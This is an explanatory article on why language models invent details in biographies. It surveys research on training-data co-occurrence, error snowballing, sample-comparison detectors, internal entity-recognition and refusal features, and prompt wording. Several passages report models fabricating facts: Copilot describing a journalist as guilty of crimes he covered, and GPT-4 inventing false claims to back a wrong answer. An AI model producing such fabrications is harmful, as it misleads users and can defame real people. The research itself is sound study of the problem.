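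Hu and colleagues conclude that wrong answers come from specific associations, such as those between a scientist and an award or a university, rather than from fame itself. The ten questions that every model got wrong in every setting fit this conclusion. Five were about education and three were about an award, and errors in false biographies are also common in both areas. But the researchers could not see the training text and did not count these associations, so they have ruled out one simple explanation without confirming their own. They also say that their test does not cover details a model invents because it lacks the facts.

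A request for a biography is more like the open questions, because it names one person and leaves the rest to the model. The scientist test is closer to a prompt that describes someone but does not fit a better-known person with a similar career. Knowledge overshadowing would predict more errors there if the other person is famous. In these models, fame seems to have reduced errors instead, at least when the prompt names both people.

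### Can one false detail be traced?

To learn why a particular model wrote that Martin Monperrus has a doctorate from Lille, a researcher would have to search its training text for mentions of him, because averages over thousands of questions do not explain a single answer.

Public tools make this possible for some text. *INFINI-GRAM MINI* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a search engine for 46 terabytes of text, including the Pile and three web crawls from early 2025. The engine counts how often an exact string appears and retrieves the documents that contain it, usually within seconds. Such strings are often called n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words or tokens.

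The search is fast because the text is indexed beforehand. A standard index called a suffix array lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by what follows it. All the places where "Martin Monperrus" begins are therefore next to each other in the list, and the program can count them by finding the first and the last. An earlier index of this type took up six times as much space as the text. Xu and colleagues keep only every 32nd entry, along with a compressed rearrangement of the text from which the program can work out the others. Their index is less than half the size of the text.

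The Allen Institute for AI has made the training text of its OLMo models public. Its tool OLMoTrace marks the parts of an OLMo model's answer that occur word for word in that text and shows the matching documents.

These tools are good at finding copied errors. If a web page had wrongly said that Monperrus had a doctorate from Lille, in the same words the model used, the search would find it. They are much less useful for confabulation, which typically combines common pieces in a new way. The words "was born in Naples in 1958" may well appear in many documents, none of which mention Ilario Pestovane. Finding those documents would not explain why the model applied the words to him.

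A search of the training text that finds no match is also hard to interpret, because the text can easily contain the same claim in other words. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, searched a training text of 1.3 trillion tokens for phrases from ordinary questions people had asked. About 21% of the four-token phrases and 44% of the five-token phrases did not occur in it. One of the missing phrases was "asked king to send him".

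To look for co-occurrence instead of copying, a researcher could retrieve every document that names Monperrus and count the universities in them. If Lille came up more often than Rennes, co-occurrence would be a plausible cause, but the evidence would still be only a correlation. For most of the models he tested, the researcher would also have to search text other than the training data, which the developers have not released. Another technique, influence functions, estimates how much a single training document changed a particular answer. Elazar and colleagues cite work from 2022 which found that existing methods of this kind could not reliably trace facts to their sources.

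Zhang, Gotti and colleagues tested whether phrase counts could at least help detect false answers. They had two open models, with 3 and 7 billion weights, answer questions from three standard tests, and counted how often phrases from the questions and answers appeared in the models' training text. They scored each count by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher count than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

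For general knowledge questions, the counts for phrases in the question scored only about 0.6. The probability the model gave to its own answer was a better guide. Common questions got better answers on average, but very common answers were often false, and some did not answer the question. For example, a model asked when the Tower of London was finished wrote only "Q:", as if starting another question.

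Combining the counts with the model's probabilities raised a simple classifier's accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1% on one set of general knowledge questions and from 58.8% to 72.7% on a harder set. Results on the harder set varied a lot between runs.

This weakly supports using training counts as a warning, but it is not strong evidence against co-occurrence as a cause. The study counted how common each phrase was, but not how often the subject of a question appeared with the answer, and even a rare name can appear mostly alongside one other name or word.

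### The court reporter

Martin Bernklau, a German journalist, reported on criminal trials for years. In 2024, Microsoft's chatbot Copilot described him as guilty of crimes he had covered.

Co-occurrence could produce this error. A court reporter's name appears at the top of each article about a crime. German newspapers often shorten or withhold defendants' names, so the reporter's may be the only full name on the page. A reporter who covers many trials will also appear beside many crimes, while most defendants appear beside one. A model that followed the subject shortcut would connect Bernklau with those crimes without distinguishing "reported on" from "was convicted of". BERT made the same kind of error when it answered "France" despite the word "not".

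The phrase shortcut could also have contributed. In text about crimes, a sentence that begins with a man's name and continues with "was convicted of" is usually about a defendant. Once the model was predicting crime reporting, it may have been more likely to describe a named person as a defendant than as a journalist.

Copilot's errors about Bernklau may have had other causes. Copilot can search the web and put the results into the prompt. If it retrieved Bernklau's articles, the model may have misread them, and how often words appeared together in its training text may have mattered little. It could also have copied a false statement from a web page or confused him with someone else. The errors would look much the same in each case.

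An exact search of public web text could help with some of these by turning up an existing false accusation or a namesake with a criminal record, and by counting the pages that put Bernklau's name beside a crime. It could not show which pages Copilot retrieved or what its underlying model had learned. We also can't infer how strong the effect should be here from measurements on other facts. In BERT, the subject shortcut was powerful for capitals and almost absent for birthplaces, and none of these studies measured it for criminal convictions.

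A better test would change one thing at a time. Researchers could train one copy of an open model on invented court reports that all carry the same reporter's name, train another copy on the same reports with a different name on each, and then ask both about that reporter. To test the effect of web search, they could put the articles in the prompt with and without the byline. They could also ask an existing chatbot about a hundred court reporters and a hundred sports reporters of similar prominence. If co-occurrence caused the accusations against Bernklau, the chatbot should falsely report convictions for more of the court reporters than the sports reporters.

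## How does one invented detail shape the next?

When a model writes that Ilario Pestovane was born in Naples, those words become part of the text it uses to predict everything that follows. Nothing in the text marks the birthplace as a guess, so it affects later details much as a true birthplace would.

The chain rule of probability expresses this for a whole biography. If the biography consists of the tokens w₁ to wₙ, then

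p(w₁, …, wₙ | prompt) = p(w₁ | prompt) × p(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × … × p(wₙ | prompt, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The formula makes no distinction between true and false tokens.

### Born in Naples, studied in Naples

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "Naples" a probability of 0.3 after "Pestovane was born in". Later it has to name his university. If the text already says Naples, the University of Naples has a probability of 0.6, and after any other city it has 0.03. Before the model has written a birthplace, the university's overall probability is

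0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.03 ≈ 0.20

Once "Naples" is in the text, the probability of the university triples to 0.6. It rises only because the program picked Naples from several possible cities. The model has no new information about Pestovane.

The birthplace and the university appear together with a probability of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. If the model chose them independently, the probability would be 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The biography is coherent because many real people study near their birthplace, and the training text reflects this. The model guessed the birthplace and then based the university on that guess, so the two details don't corroborate each other, even if they seem to a reader to do so.

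A second sample has a 70% chance of starting with a different city. If that city is Milan, the probability of the University of Naples drops to 3%, and a university in Milan becomes much more likely. The result is another coherent but equally false biography.

*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes such chains to the associations a model learns between phrases. In its example, a mention of "Lion King" strengthens the association with Elton John. In the same way, a model that gives the wrong birthplace for a real composer who was born and educated in Turin could then give the wrong university.

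### False claims in support of a false answer

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested whether an early mistake can lead a model to make claims that it would otherwise reject. They gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, one on each of these topics: whether a number was prime, whether a series of flights connected two cities, and whether any US senator had both represented a certain state and attended a certain college. More than 95% of the time, both models answered "Yes" or "No" before giving any reasoning. On average, ChatGPT was wrong on 60% of the questions and GPT-4 on 83%, and both models then justified their wrong answers with false claims.

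For instance, the researchers asked GPT-4 whether any senator from New Hampshire had attended the University of Pennsylvania. The correct answer was no, but GPT-4 began with "Yes" and named John P. Hale. It then correctly wrote that Hale had graduated from Bowdoin College, but falsely added that he had later attended Pennsylvania's law school. When the researchers asked in a new session whether Hale's alma mater was the University of Pennsylvania, GPT-4 answered no and named Bowdoin.

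Across the three sets, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims in a separate session, and ChatGPT rejected 67%. These figures may overstate how well the models recognised their errors, because the correct reply to a question about a false claim was always "no", so a model that leaned towards "no" would score well regardless. Still, GPT-4 produced the right college for Hale, so a missing fact does not explain that error.

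Zhang, Press and colleagues suspect a mismatch between training and use, known as exposure bias. In pretraining, the model learns to continue text from real documents, so it has had little training in continuing text that contains its own mistakes, as it must when it writes.

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the questions reduced the average error rate to 9% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4, and neither model invented a senator. This worked because the models no longer gave their answer in the first word. It is less clear how the prompt would help with a biography, which has no single answer to postpone. The researchers expected errors to build on each other in open-ended writing too, but they did not test this.

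### Errors within a biography

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, tested long answers from open models in the Qwen3, OLMo 3 and Llama 3 families with their reasoning mode off. Another model checked the claims using web search. In the biographies, most of the models made false claims at a higher rate towards the end. For Qwen3-32B, about 14% of claims were false at the start, and the rate roughly tripled by the end.

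This could happen even if errors had no effect on each other, because biographies tend to begin with well-known facts and move on to obscure ones. Chakrabarti therefore also compared neighbouring claims in answers on 401 general topics. In the smallest Qwen3 model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one, compared with 1.71 times in the version with 8 billion weights.

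After a true claim, 74% of the small model's next claims were false, compared with 29% for the larger model. The published figures imply that after a false claim, these rates rose to about 80% and 50%. The small model's high starting rate limited how large the ratio between its two rates could be, but the larger model also had the bigger increase in percentage points, about 21 compared with 6. The larger model still made fewer false claims overall.

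Neighbouring claims may also both be false because the model knows little about that part of the subject, such as a person's schooling. To look for a causal effect, Chakrabarti changed how the models continued after their first false claim. A stronger model scored the possible next tokens, and where the two models disagreed, the program lowered the probability of tokens on which the disagreement was far from its average. The share of false claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35–74% across six models, so the first error did not make the later ones inevitable. Some of the improvement may have come from the stronger model's knowledge, though, and Chakrabarti presents the result as an upper limit on what such a method could achieve.

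In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave a model a prompt that listed a number for each of many common words. At every turn, the model had to add one word's number to a running total. The researchers rewrote the record of its earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, then checked whether the model did the hundredth addition correctly, starting from whatever total came before it.

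Models made more new errors when a record of running totals contained more planted ones. Even models with over 200 billion weights did this, though they made almost no mistakes when the record had no errors. A wrong total does not make the next addition harder, so the models seem to have continued the pattern of an error-filled text. GPT-3 similarly wrote worse stories after a prompt that suggested an amateur author. A false detail might therefore affect later ones that have no obvious connection with it, although a running total is very different from a biography.

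### Models that can revise

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before their final answer, so they can revisit what they have written. In the running-total task, planted errors did not affect Qwen3 models with reasoning on, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues noticed that the models' reasoning did not refer to those answers, which may explain why.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, looked at whether models treat their own errors differently from other people's. He put the same error, such as "The answer is 3" for 1 + 1, either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. From the two accuracies he calculated a "blind spot":

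blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text) / (accuracy with the error in the user's text)

The 14 open models without reasoning had an average blind spot of 64.5%, meaning they were that much less likely to recover from an error in their own text than from the same error in a user's message. At that rate, a model that recovered from 80% of the errors in a user's message would recover from only about 28% of them in its own text. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. In the other models, adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%.

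Most of these planted errors were in arithmetic, where a model can redo the calculation. Tsui also collected errors that models had made on their own, in mathematics and in factual answers, and presented them as if a user had written them. The models caught only 4–11% of these, far below the rates in the senator and prime-number tests, perhaps because the errors in those tests were easy to check.

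Reasoning models can also build on their own mistakes. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) examined 20 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 wrongly concluded that no path connected two points in a large network. In 15 of them, the model left out a link it had listed earlier, then reasoned consistently along the wrong branch.

*PHRBench* (2026) added false statements to the prompts for science and coding questions and tested 18 models. Accuracy was 7.7 percentage points lower on average than with true statements, and GPT-5.2 had the largest drop, from 61.6% to 44.7%. Models rarely both corrected the false statement and reached the right answer.

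For Pestovane, the best that revision could do is remove "Naples" and whatever the model had built on it.

### Comparing several answers

A second sample may give Pestovane a different life, so disagreement between samples is a sign of invention. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) tested this on biographies in *SelfCheckGPT*. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people in the WikiBio dataset, and labelled the 1,908 sentences by hand. Only 27% of the sentences were accurate, while 33% contained some false information and 40% were entirely invented.

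For each passage, they generated 20 more at a temperature of 1. In the most accurate version of their method, a language model judged whether each new passage supported a given sentence. The sentence's score is

S = (1/20) × Σ xₙ

where xₙ is 0 if passage n supports the sentence, 1 if it does not, and 0.5 if the judgement is unclear. With the invented probabilities above, about six of 20 new biographies would place Pestovane's birth in Naples, so that claim would score about 0.7. About four would mention the University of Naples, for a score of about 0.8.

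The researchers measured how well the scores ranked false sentences above true ones, on a scale where 100 is perfect. A random ranking would get 73, because 73% of the sentences were at least partly false. The method got 93.4, and methods that used GPT-3's own token probabilities got at most 87.5. It did almost as well as a check against the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, which got 93.6. Finding the true sentences was harder. The method got 67 on that task, where a random ranking would get 27.

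Detectors of this type work much better on some subjects than on others. In *SelfCheck-Eval* (2025), their rankings of the WikiBio passages had a correlation of about 0.74 with human labels, but the correlation was only 0.05 to 0.17 for answers to competition mathematics.

Samples can also differ in wording without differing in meaning. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* deals with this by grouping answers that imply each other, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". It then computes

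semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

where P(c) is the probability of the group c, or simply the share of samples in it. If Naples has a probability of 0.3 and seven other cities have 0.1 each, the entropy is about 1.97. If one city has 0.95 and another 0.05, it is about 0.20.

The researchers applied semantic entropy to GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who had a Wikipedia page but little other coverage online. They split the biographies into 150 claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and had GPT-4 answer every question three more times. Semantic entropy identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, but it can raise false alarms. In a separate test, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers, and answers about dates of birth will often differ in this way.

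Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, compared a sentence the model had written with a second version of it. To get the second version, they kept the text before the sentence, removed the detail at its end, and had the model fill the gap again. For William T. Freeman, an MIT professor born in 1957, ChatGPT first gave a birth date of 15 August 1955 and then the year 1960.

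In descriptions of 30 people and other subjects, the method produced contradictions for 17.7% of ChatGPT's sentences and 15.7% of GPT-4's. In 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions, both sentences were false, so choosing between them would usually not have given the right answer. Mündler and colleagues instead had a model delete the conflicting details. The revised sentence said only that Freeman was born in the United States. The model kept the country because the second sentence didn't mention one, although nothing had confirmed it.

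### Inventions that do not change

When a model's answers contradict each other, at least one must be false. But methods that compare answers can't detect an invention that the model repeats often enough, because agreement doesn't prove that an answer is true. For example, if a model wrongly gave Naples as someone's birthplace with a probability of 0.95, an average of 19 out of 20 samples would agree, and the false birthplace would look like a well-known fact.

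A low sampling temperature can produce some of this agreement. If Naples had a probability of 0.3 and seven other cities had 0.1 each, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would raise the probability of Naples to about 0.56. The samples would agree more, although the model would have no more information about Pestovane.

Keeping the earlier text has a similar effect. Someone who regenerates the whole biography will get the University of Naples about 20% of the time. Someone who keeps "born in Naples" and regenerates only the next sentence will get it 60% of the time, so the second invention will look more reliable than the first. Chakrabarti found a pattern like this in four Qwen3 models. Semantic entropy was 28–34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a run, and the follow-on claims were almost four times as common.

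Other inventions are stable from the start. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that models gave some false answers with high certainty and repeated them across different settings. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) calls such errors "stubborn" and notes that methods based on disagreement will misclassify them as facts. The developers of semantic entropy do not claim that their method detects them. A strong link between surname and birthplace can produce the same stability, as it did when Wang and colleagues tested detectors.

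Comparing samples would probably show that Pestovane's city, university and year of birth were invented, since many answers are plausible for each. It would be much less likely to show that his nationality was invented, since his name might lead the model to call him Italian in all 20 biographies.

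## Where inside the network do these influences act?

The experiments so far changed a prompt or a training text and looked at the output. Researchers who have a model's weights can also record the numbers it computes while producing an answer, change some of them, and see whether the answer changes. This can show that a particular part of the network contributed to the answer, which a correlation alone cannot show.

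### Layers, heads and scores

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state, and each layer adds to these numbers. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, has 28 layers and 2,048 numbers per token.

Each layer has attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and each head computes how much to take from each token. The MLP processes each token's hidden state separately. After the last layer, the network turns the final token's hidden state into scores that set the probability of each possible next token.

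Because the layers only add to the hidden state, the score of a token w is roughly a sum:

s(w) ≈ c₁(w) + c₂(w) + … + c_K(w)

where c_k(w) is the contribution of the kth head or MLP. The sum is only approximate because the network rescales the hidden state before computing the scores. A researcher can use it to list the heads that made "Chicago" more probable and those that made it less probable. The list misses any head that acts indirectly, by changing what later heads do.

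*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2023 account of how a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of". Early layers gather stored information about Obama into the hidden states of his name. Attention heads in the middle layers carry this information to the last token, "of", where the upper layers extract "Honolulu". A token's hidden state can't depend on later text, so the model gathers its associations with Obama without using the words "born in", and these associations may well include Chicago.

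### Adding up the scores

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, looked at how a model gets from these associations to one answer. They gave Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, 106 prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", and measured what its parts contributed to the scores. They found four kinds of contribution:

- **Subject heads** attend to the name and raise the scores of things associated with it, whatever the question. One raised "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt asked for his country.
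- **Relation heads** attend to the phrase, here "is in the country of", and raise many countries, whatever the subject.
- **Mixed heads** attend to both and favour the correct answer.
- **MLPs** at the last token raise many answers of the right type, with no preference for the correct one.

Most of these parts could not have produced the right answer alone. Italy ranked first because it is a country and is associated with the Colosseum, and both facts raise its score. The runners-up show the two contributions separately. Albania, a country with no connection to the Colosseum, came second, and Rome, which is not a country, came third. For "Stephen Hawking is a professor at the university of", the model ranked Cambridge first, followed by Edinburgh, Manchester and Oxford.

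Subject heads and relation heads resemble two of the shortcuts that Elazar and colleagues measured in BERT, following the subject and following the phrase. Together they could produce a wrong answer that neither would produce alone. This table uses invented contributions to four possible next words after "Barack Obama was born in the city of":

| Next word | From the name | From "born in the city of" | Total |
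|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 3.0 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Honolulu | 3.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| New York | 1.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| president | 4.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |

The name alone would produce "president", and the phrase alone would produce "New York". Chicago is not first in either column, but it has the highest total. If these were the only four options, its probability would be 0.51 and Honolulu's 0.19. If a mixed head that has learned the actual birthplace adds 1.5 to Honolulu, Honolulu's total becomes 6.0 and its probability rises to 0.51. A model can therefore store the right fact and still give the wrong city if the fact's contribution is too small.

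Chughtai and colleagues kept only prompts where the correct answer was among the model's top ten, so applying their findings to wrong answers is an extrapolation. They also did not measure how important each mechanism was, and they describe the border between mixed heads and the others as fuzzy. They found the same types of head in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights. But in preliminary results, relation heads depended more on the subject in larger models, so the clear division between head types may not hold in current models.

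### Co-occurrence and facts in different layers

A model may store a co-occurrence and a usable fact in different places, but the table treats every contribution alike. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues taught open models 20 invented pairs of facts, each giving a country's capital and an animal the capital is famous for. One version of the training text stated every fact directly in ten wordings, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton."

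The other version only implied the facts. A passage assigned a colour to each of several cities, then stated the colour of Andoria's capital. To predict that colour, the model had to learn which city was the capital. Because the passage also named other cities, Copperton did not stand out as the one mentioned most often with Andoria.

After training on either version, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights answered every simple question correctly. But with the direct statements, it got only 58.2% of multiple-choice questions right, and 38.8% of questions that combined two facts, such as which animal Andoria's capital is famous for. With the implied facts, it got 98.8% and 92.5% right. The model trained on the direct statements also gave Copperton almost the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after "The capital city of Andoria is".

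The researchers undid the changes from this training layer by layer to find where the model had stored each kind of knowledge. When the model had learned from direct statements, its answers to simple questions depended mainly on the middle layers. Its multiple-choice answers depended on the lowest third of the layers, whichever text it had seen. This fits the account that early layers gather stored facts about a name.

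Zhang and colleagues then reset the upper two thirds of the layers and trained the model again on the direct statements. Its multiple-choice score rose from 58.2% to 71.3%, and its score on two-fact questions from 38.8% to 51.2%. Training only the lower layers from the start did not produce these gains. The researchers think the co-occurrences were stored in the lower layers when no others were available. Each kind of knowledge therefore tends to end up in certain layers but is not confined to them.

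Resetting also helped a Llama model with 70 billion weights, so the effect is not limited to small models. But all these models were trained on the new facts after pretraining. Facts that appear in thousands of different contexts during pretraining may be stored differently.

### Attention to the word that matters

In knowledge overshadowing, a model ignores the word that rules out a better-known answer. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, looked for the cause in the attention heads. They trained Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights on random tokens. Each prompt had four tokens shared with other prompts and one that set it apart. Each rare prompt shared its four tokens with 5, 25 or 100 common prompts, which all led to the same answer, different from the rare prompt's.

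Early in training, the models often gave the common answer to nearly all the rare prompts, but by the end they had stopped. Heads that put more than an even share of their attention (20%, with five tokens) on the distinguishing token appeared as these errors declined and tended to disappear when the errors increased. The researchers trace this to the training loss. Rare prompts account for little of it at first, so training concentrates on the common prompts. Once the model has learned those, the rare prompts matter more.

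Larger models began to make these errors earlier but also recovered faster, so the finding that overshadowing grows with model size may depend on when training stops. More training data slowed the recovery, which may be one reason these errors persist in models trained on trillions of tokens.

Because timing alone does not prove that the heads caused the recovery, Huang and colleagues also intervened in a model with 410 million weights that they had trained on invented facts in ordinary language. For a few prompts that still produced the common answer, they removed connections that did little to distinguish the rare prompt from the common one. The reduced network gave the correct answer, so the full model must already have contained the information needed to produce it.

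This is far from a general fix, because the researchers searched for a separate set of connections for each prompt and favoured those that made the rare answer more likely. They also chose prompts from a stage of training when the model was already recovering.

### Errors that look like recall

Cheang and colleagues tested how far wrong answers in general depend on the person's name. They gave 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates to Llama 3 (8 billion weights) and Mistral 7B. For each answer, they blocked attention from the name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. They measured this change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and largest for distributions with no overlap.

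They called a wrong answer "associated" if blocking the name changed the probabilities more than it did for the average correct answer, and "unassociated" otherwise. To illustrate the difference, they use Obama's birth in Chicago as an associated error. The unassociated one is a birth in Portland for Brenda Johnston, about whom the model knows nothing relevant. These are the results for Llama 3:

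| | Correct | Associated error | Unassociated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 3,506 | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| Share for the least popular people | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Share for the most popular people | 52% | 14% | 34% |
| Similarity of hidden states at layer 25 | about 0.2 | about 0.2 | about 0.5 |

Popularity was measured by monthly views of a person's Wikipedia page. Associated errors, which depend strongly on the person's name, made up about 1% of all errors for the least popular group and 29% for the most popular.

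The last row shows how similar the final token's hidden states are across different prompts, where 1 means they all point in the same direction. In the early layers, the similarity is about 0.9 in all three groups, and it falls as information about each person reaches the final token. It falls less for unassociated errors, because the wording of the prompt still largely determines the hidden states. The model also spreads its probability over many possible answers in these cases, whereas it concentrates it on a few for correct answers and associated errors.

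Some of this similarity between associated errors and correct answers follows from the sorting method, which selected errors that depended on attention to the name. The researchers therefore also corrupted the hidden states of the name and of the final token. This strongly affected both associated errors and correct answers, in much the same layers, and affected unassociated errors less. Associated errors thus seem to use the same route through the network as correctly recalled facts.

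This makes associated errors hard to detect. A classifier trained on the final token's hidden state separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance, but scored only 0.69 for associated errors. Using the probability of the answer instead gave 0.86 for unassociated errors and 0.49 for associated ones. When the researchers trained Llama 3 to decline questions that had led to unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of those that led to associated errors. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it on questions that had led to associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new questions of that kind.

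A model's answer can depend on a name even if the model has stored nothing about the person. For example, an Italian-looking name makes an Italian father's name more probable, and blocking the name removes that clue too. Cheang and colleagues left out questions such as citizenship, whose answers can often be guessed from a name, but they could not remove every clue.

### Known and unknown names

If most errors about obscure people leave such a clear trace, a model could in principle use it to decline to answer. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found signals of this kind in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google, and in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

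A hidden state mixes many pieces of information. To separate them, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, extra networks that rebuild each hidden state as the sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. These patterns are often called features, and researchers work out what a feature represents from the texts where it is active.

Ferrando and colleagues asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted each one as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Some features in the middle layers were active almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown ones. For example, one feature was active for "Michael Jordan" and the film *12 Angry Men*, and another for the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the non-existent film *20 Angry Men*.

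They then changed the strength of these features in the chat models. Turning up the unknown-name feature made Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Removing that feature's direction from the weights made it decline far less often. Turning up the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss.

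The unknown-name feature also made later attention heads attend less to the name, including the heads that normally extract facts about it. This suggests that the feature affects recall as well as whether the model declines to answer. The researchers had found the features in the base model, so post-training seems to have repurposed an existing signal. The effects were weaker in the larger models, and the added signals were strong, about twice the size of the hidden state.

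In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chat model. They traced which features had made the first word of a reply more or less likely. The model wrote "Pickleball" when it continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", but when a user asked which sport Batkin played, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him.

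A group of "can't answer" features promoted the apology. They received input from features that are active in any conversation with a user, so declining appears to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened the "can't answer" features. For Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppressed them, and the model answered "Basketball".

When the researchers turned up the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they turned the same features down for Jordan, it sometimes replied with a word such as "Hypothetical". But turning up the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make it decline to answer about Jordan. Most of the interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, so the researchers think they have found only part of the mechanism.

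The same mechanism may explain why Haiku credited a famous paper to the wrong person. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it declined. Several known-name features were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined for him too. Recognising his name had apparently turned off its default of declining without supplying a title, which left a famous paper in his field as a plausible guess.

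The features involved can also affect what the model invents. An experiment described on the Effective Altruism Forum steered entity recognition features in Gemma 2 2B. Doubling the strength of features specific to Michael Jordan in a prompt about Batkin raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the most probable answer. With the more general features in Haiku, the choice of sport had looked random.

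### Do other models decline by default?

Not all models seem to share Haiku's default. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B. The model declined 147, all of them about events after its training data ended. It declined none of 153 questions on obscure older facts and got about two thirds of the 153 wrong. In this model, a recent date seems more likely to prompt a refusal than an unfamiliar fact.

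Kazei then pushed the hidden state in a direction associated with refusing. This could make every previously false answer begin like a refusal, but only about a third continued as refusals, and the rest went back to giving an answer. Forcing the model to write the opening words of a refusal, without changing the hidden state, had the same effect. Pushing in the opposite direction turned most refusals into false answers and left correct answers unchanged, so the direction seems to control how a reply begins rather than the model's stored knowledge.

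Kazei also searched for a feature specific to confabulation but did not find a concentrated one. In Qwen, confabulation looked like the model's ordinary process of answering, except that the fact was missing.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion weights on questions that had no definite answer or came with too little information. They computed a margin before each model had written anything:

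Δ = (highest score of a token that starts an answer) − (highest score of a token that starts an abstention)

The sign of Δ matched what the models went on to do 97.6% of the time. On average, Δ favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions. Parts of the network that promoted answering acted in earlier layers than those that promoted abstaining, which were often too weak to reverse the result.

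A tenfold increase in the strength of the parts that promoted answering almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions. But even a thousandfold increase in the strength of the parts that promoted abstention barely reduced the number of unanswerable questions the models answered. Simply amplifying a model's own tendency to abstain is therefore unlikely to prevent confabulation.

The models computed useful information that they did not use. A small classifier that read the activity of these parts chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than Δ did, and there were also gains in models with 27 to 35 billion weights. However, none of the three test sets consisted of questions about obscure people. Recognising that a question has no answer is a somewhat different problem for a model from recognising that it has never read about Ilario Pestovane.

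## Does a better prompt give a truer answer?

Few users can access the features and attention heads inside a model, but anyone can reword a question. Guides to prompting advise users to include more detail, word the question carefully, tell the model it is an expert, and let it say "I don't know". These changes affect the answer in different ways, and the evidence that they make it truer is much stronger for some than for others.

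### Leaving something out

Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, used 369,837 questions from 13 standard test sets to find out which kinds GPT-4o tends to get wrong. GPT-4o wrote six paraphrases of each question and answered them. The researchers then used an automatic score, based mostly on a language model's judgement, to label answers as false. They called a question safe if none of its six answers was labelled false, borderline if one to three were, and risky if four or more were.

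GPT-4o also labelled each question for features such as negation, rare words and lack of specificity. A question lacked specificity if it left out a needed time, place or name, had several plausible readings, or did not make the task clear. One of the researchers' examples is "Tell me about Tesla", which could mean the company, its cars or its shares. A request for a biography that doesn't say which part of someone's life matters would probably count too.

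Questions that lacked specificity had 2.38 times the odds of being in a riskier category. If a specific question had a 33% chance of being risky (odds of 1 to 2), a similar unspecific one would have about a 54% chance. Questions that GPT-4o had labelled answerable had 0.33 times the odds, which would lower a 33% chance to about 14%.

The answerability figure is only a correlation, and a user can do little with it. The labelling rule counted a question as answerable if its answer could be checked against the supplied text or widely known facts, so answerable questions are partly just easy ones. Watson and colleagues point out that nobody can make a question answerable without turning it into a different question, and they had too few comparable answerable and unanswerable questions to estimate the effect of answerability.

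The data on specificity were better. Among questions with similar sources and otherwise similar features, the unspecific ones were 20 to 21 percentage points more likely to be risky than the specific ones. This was not an experiment, because nobody rewrote a vague question to see what would happen. The comparison also didn't account for how much GPT-4o had learned about the subject.

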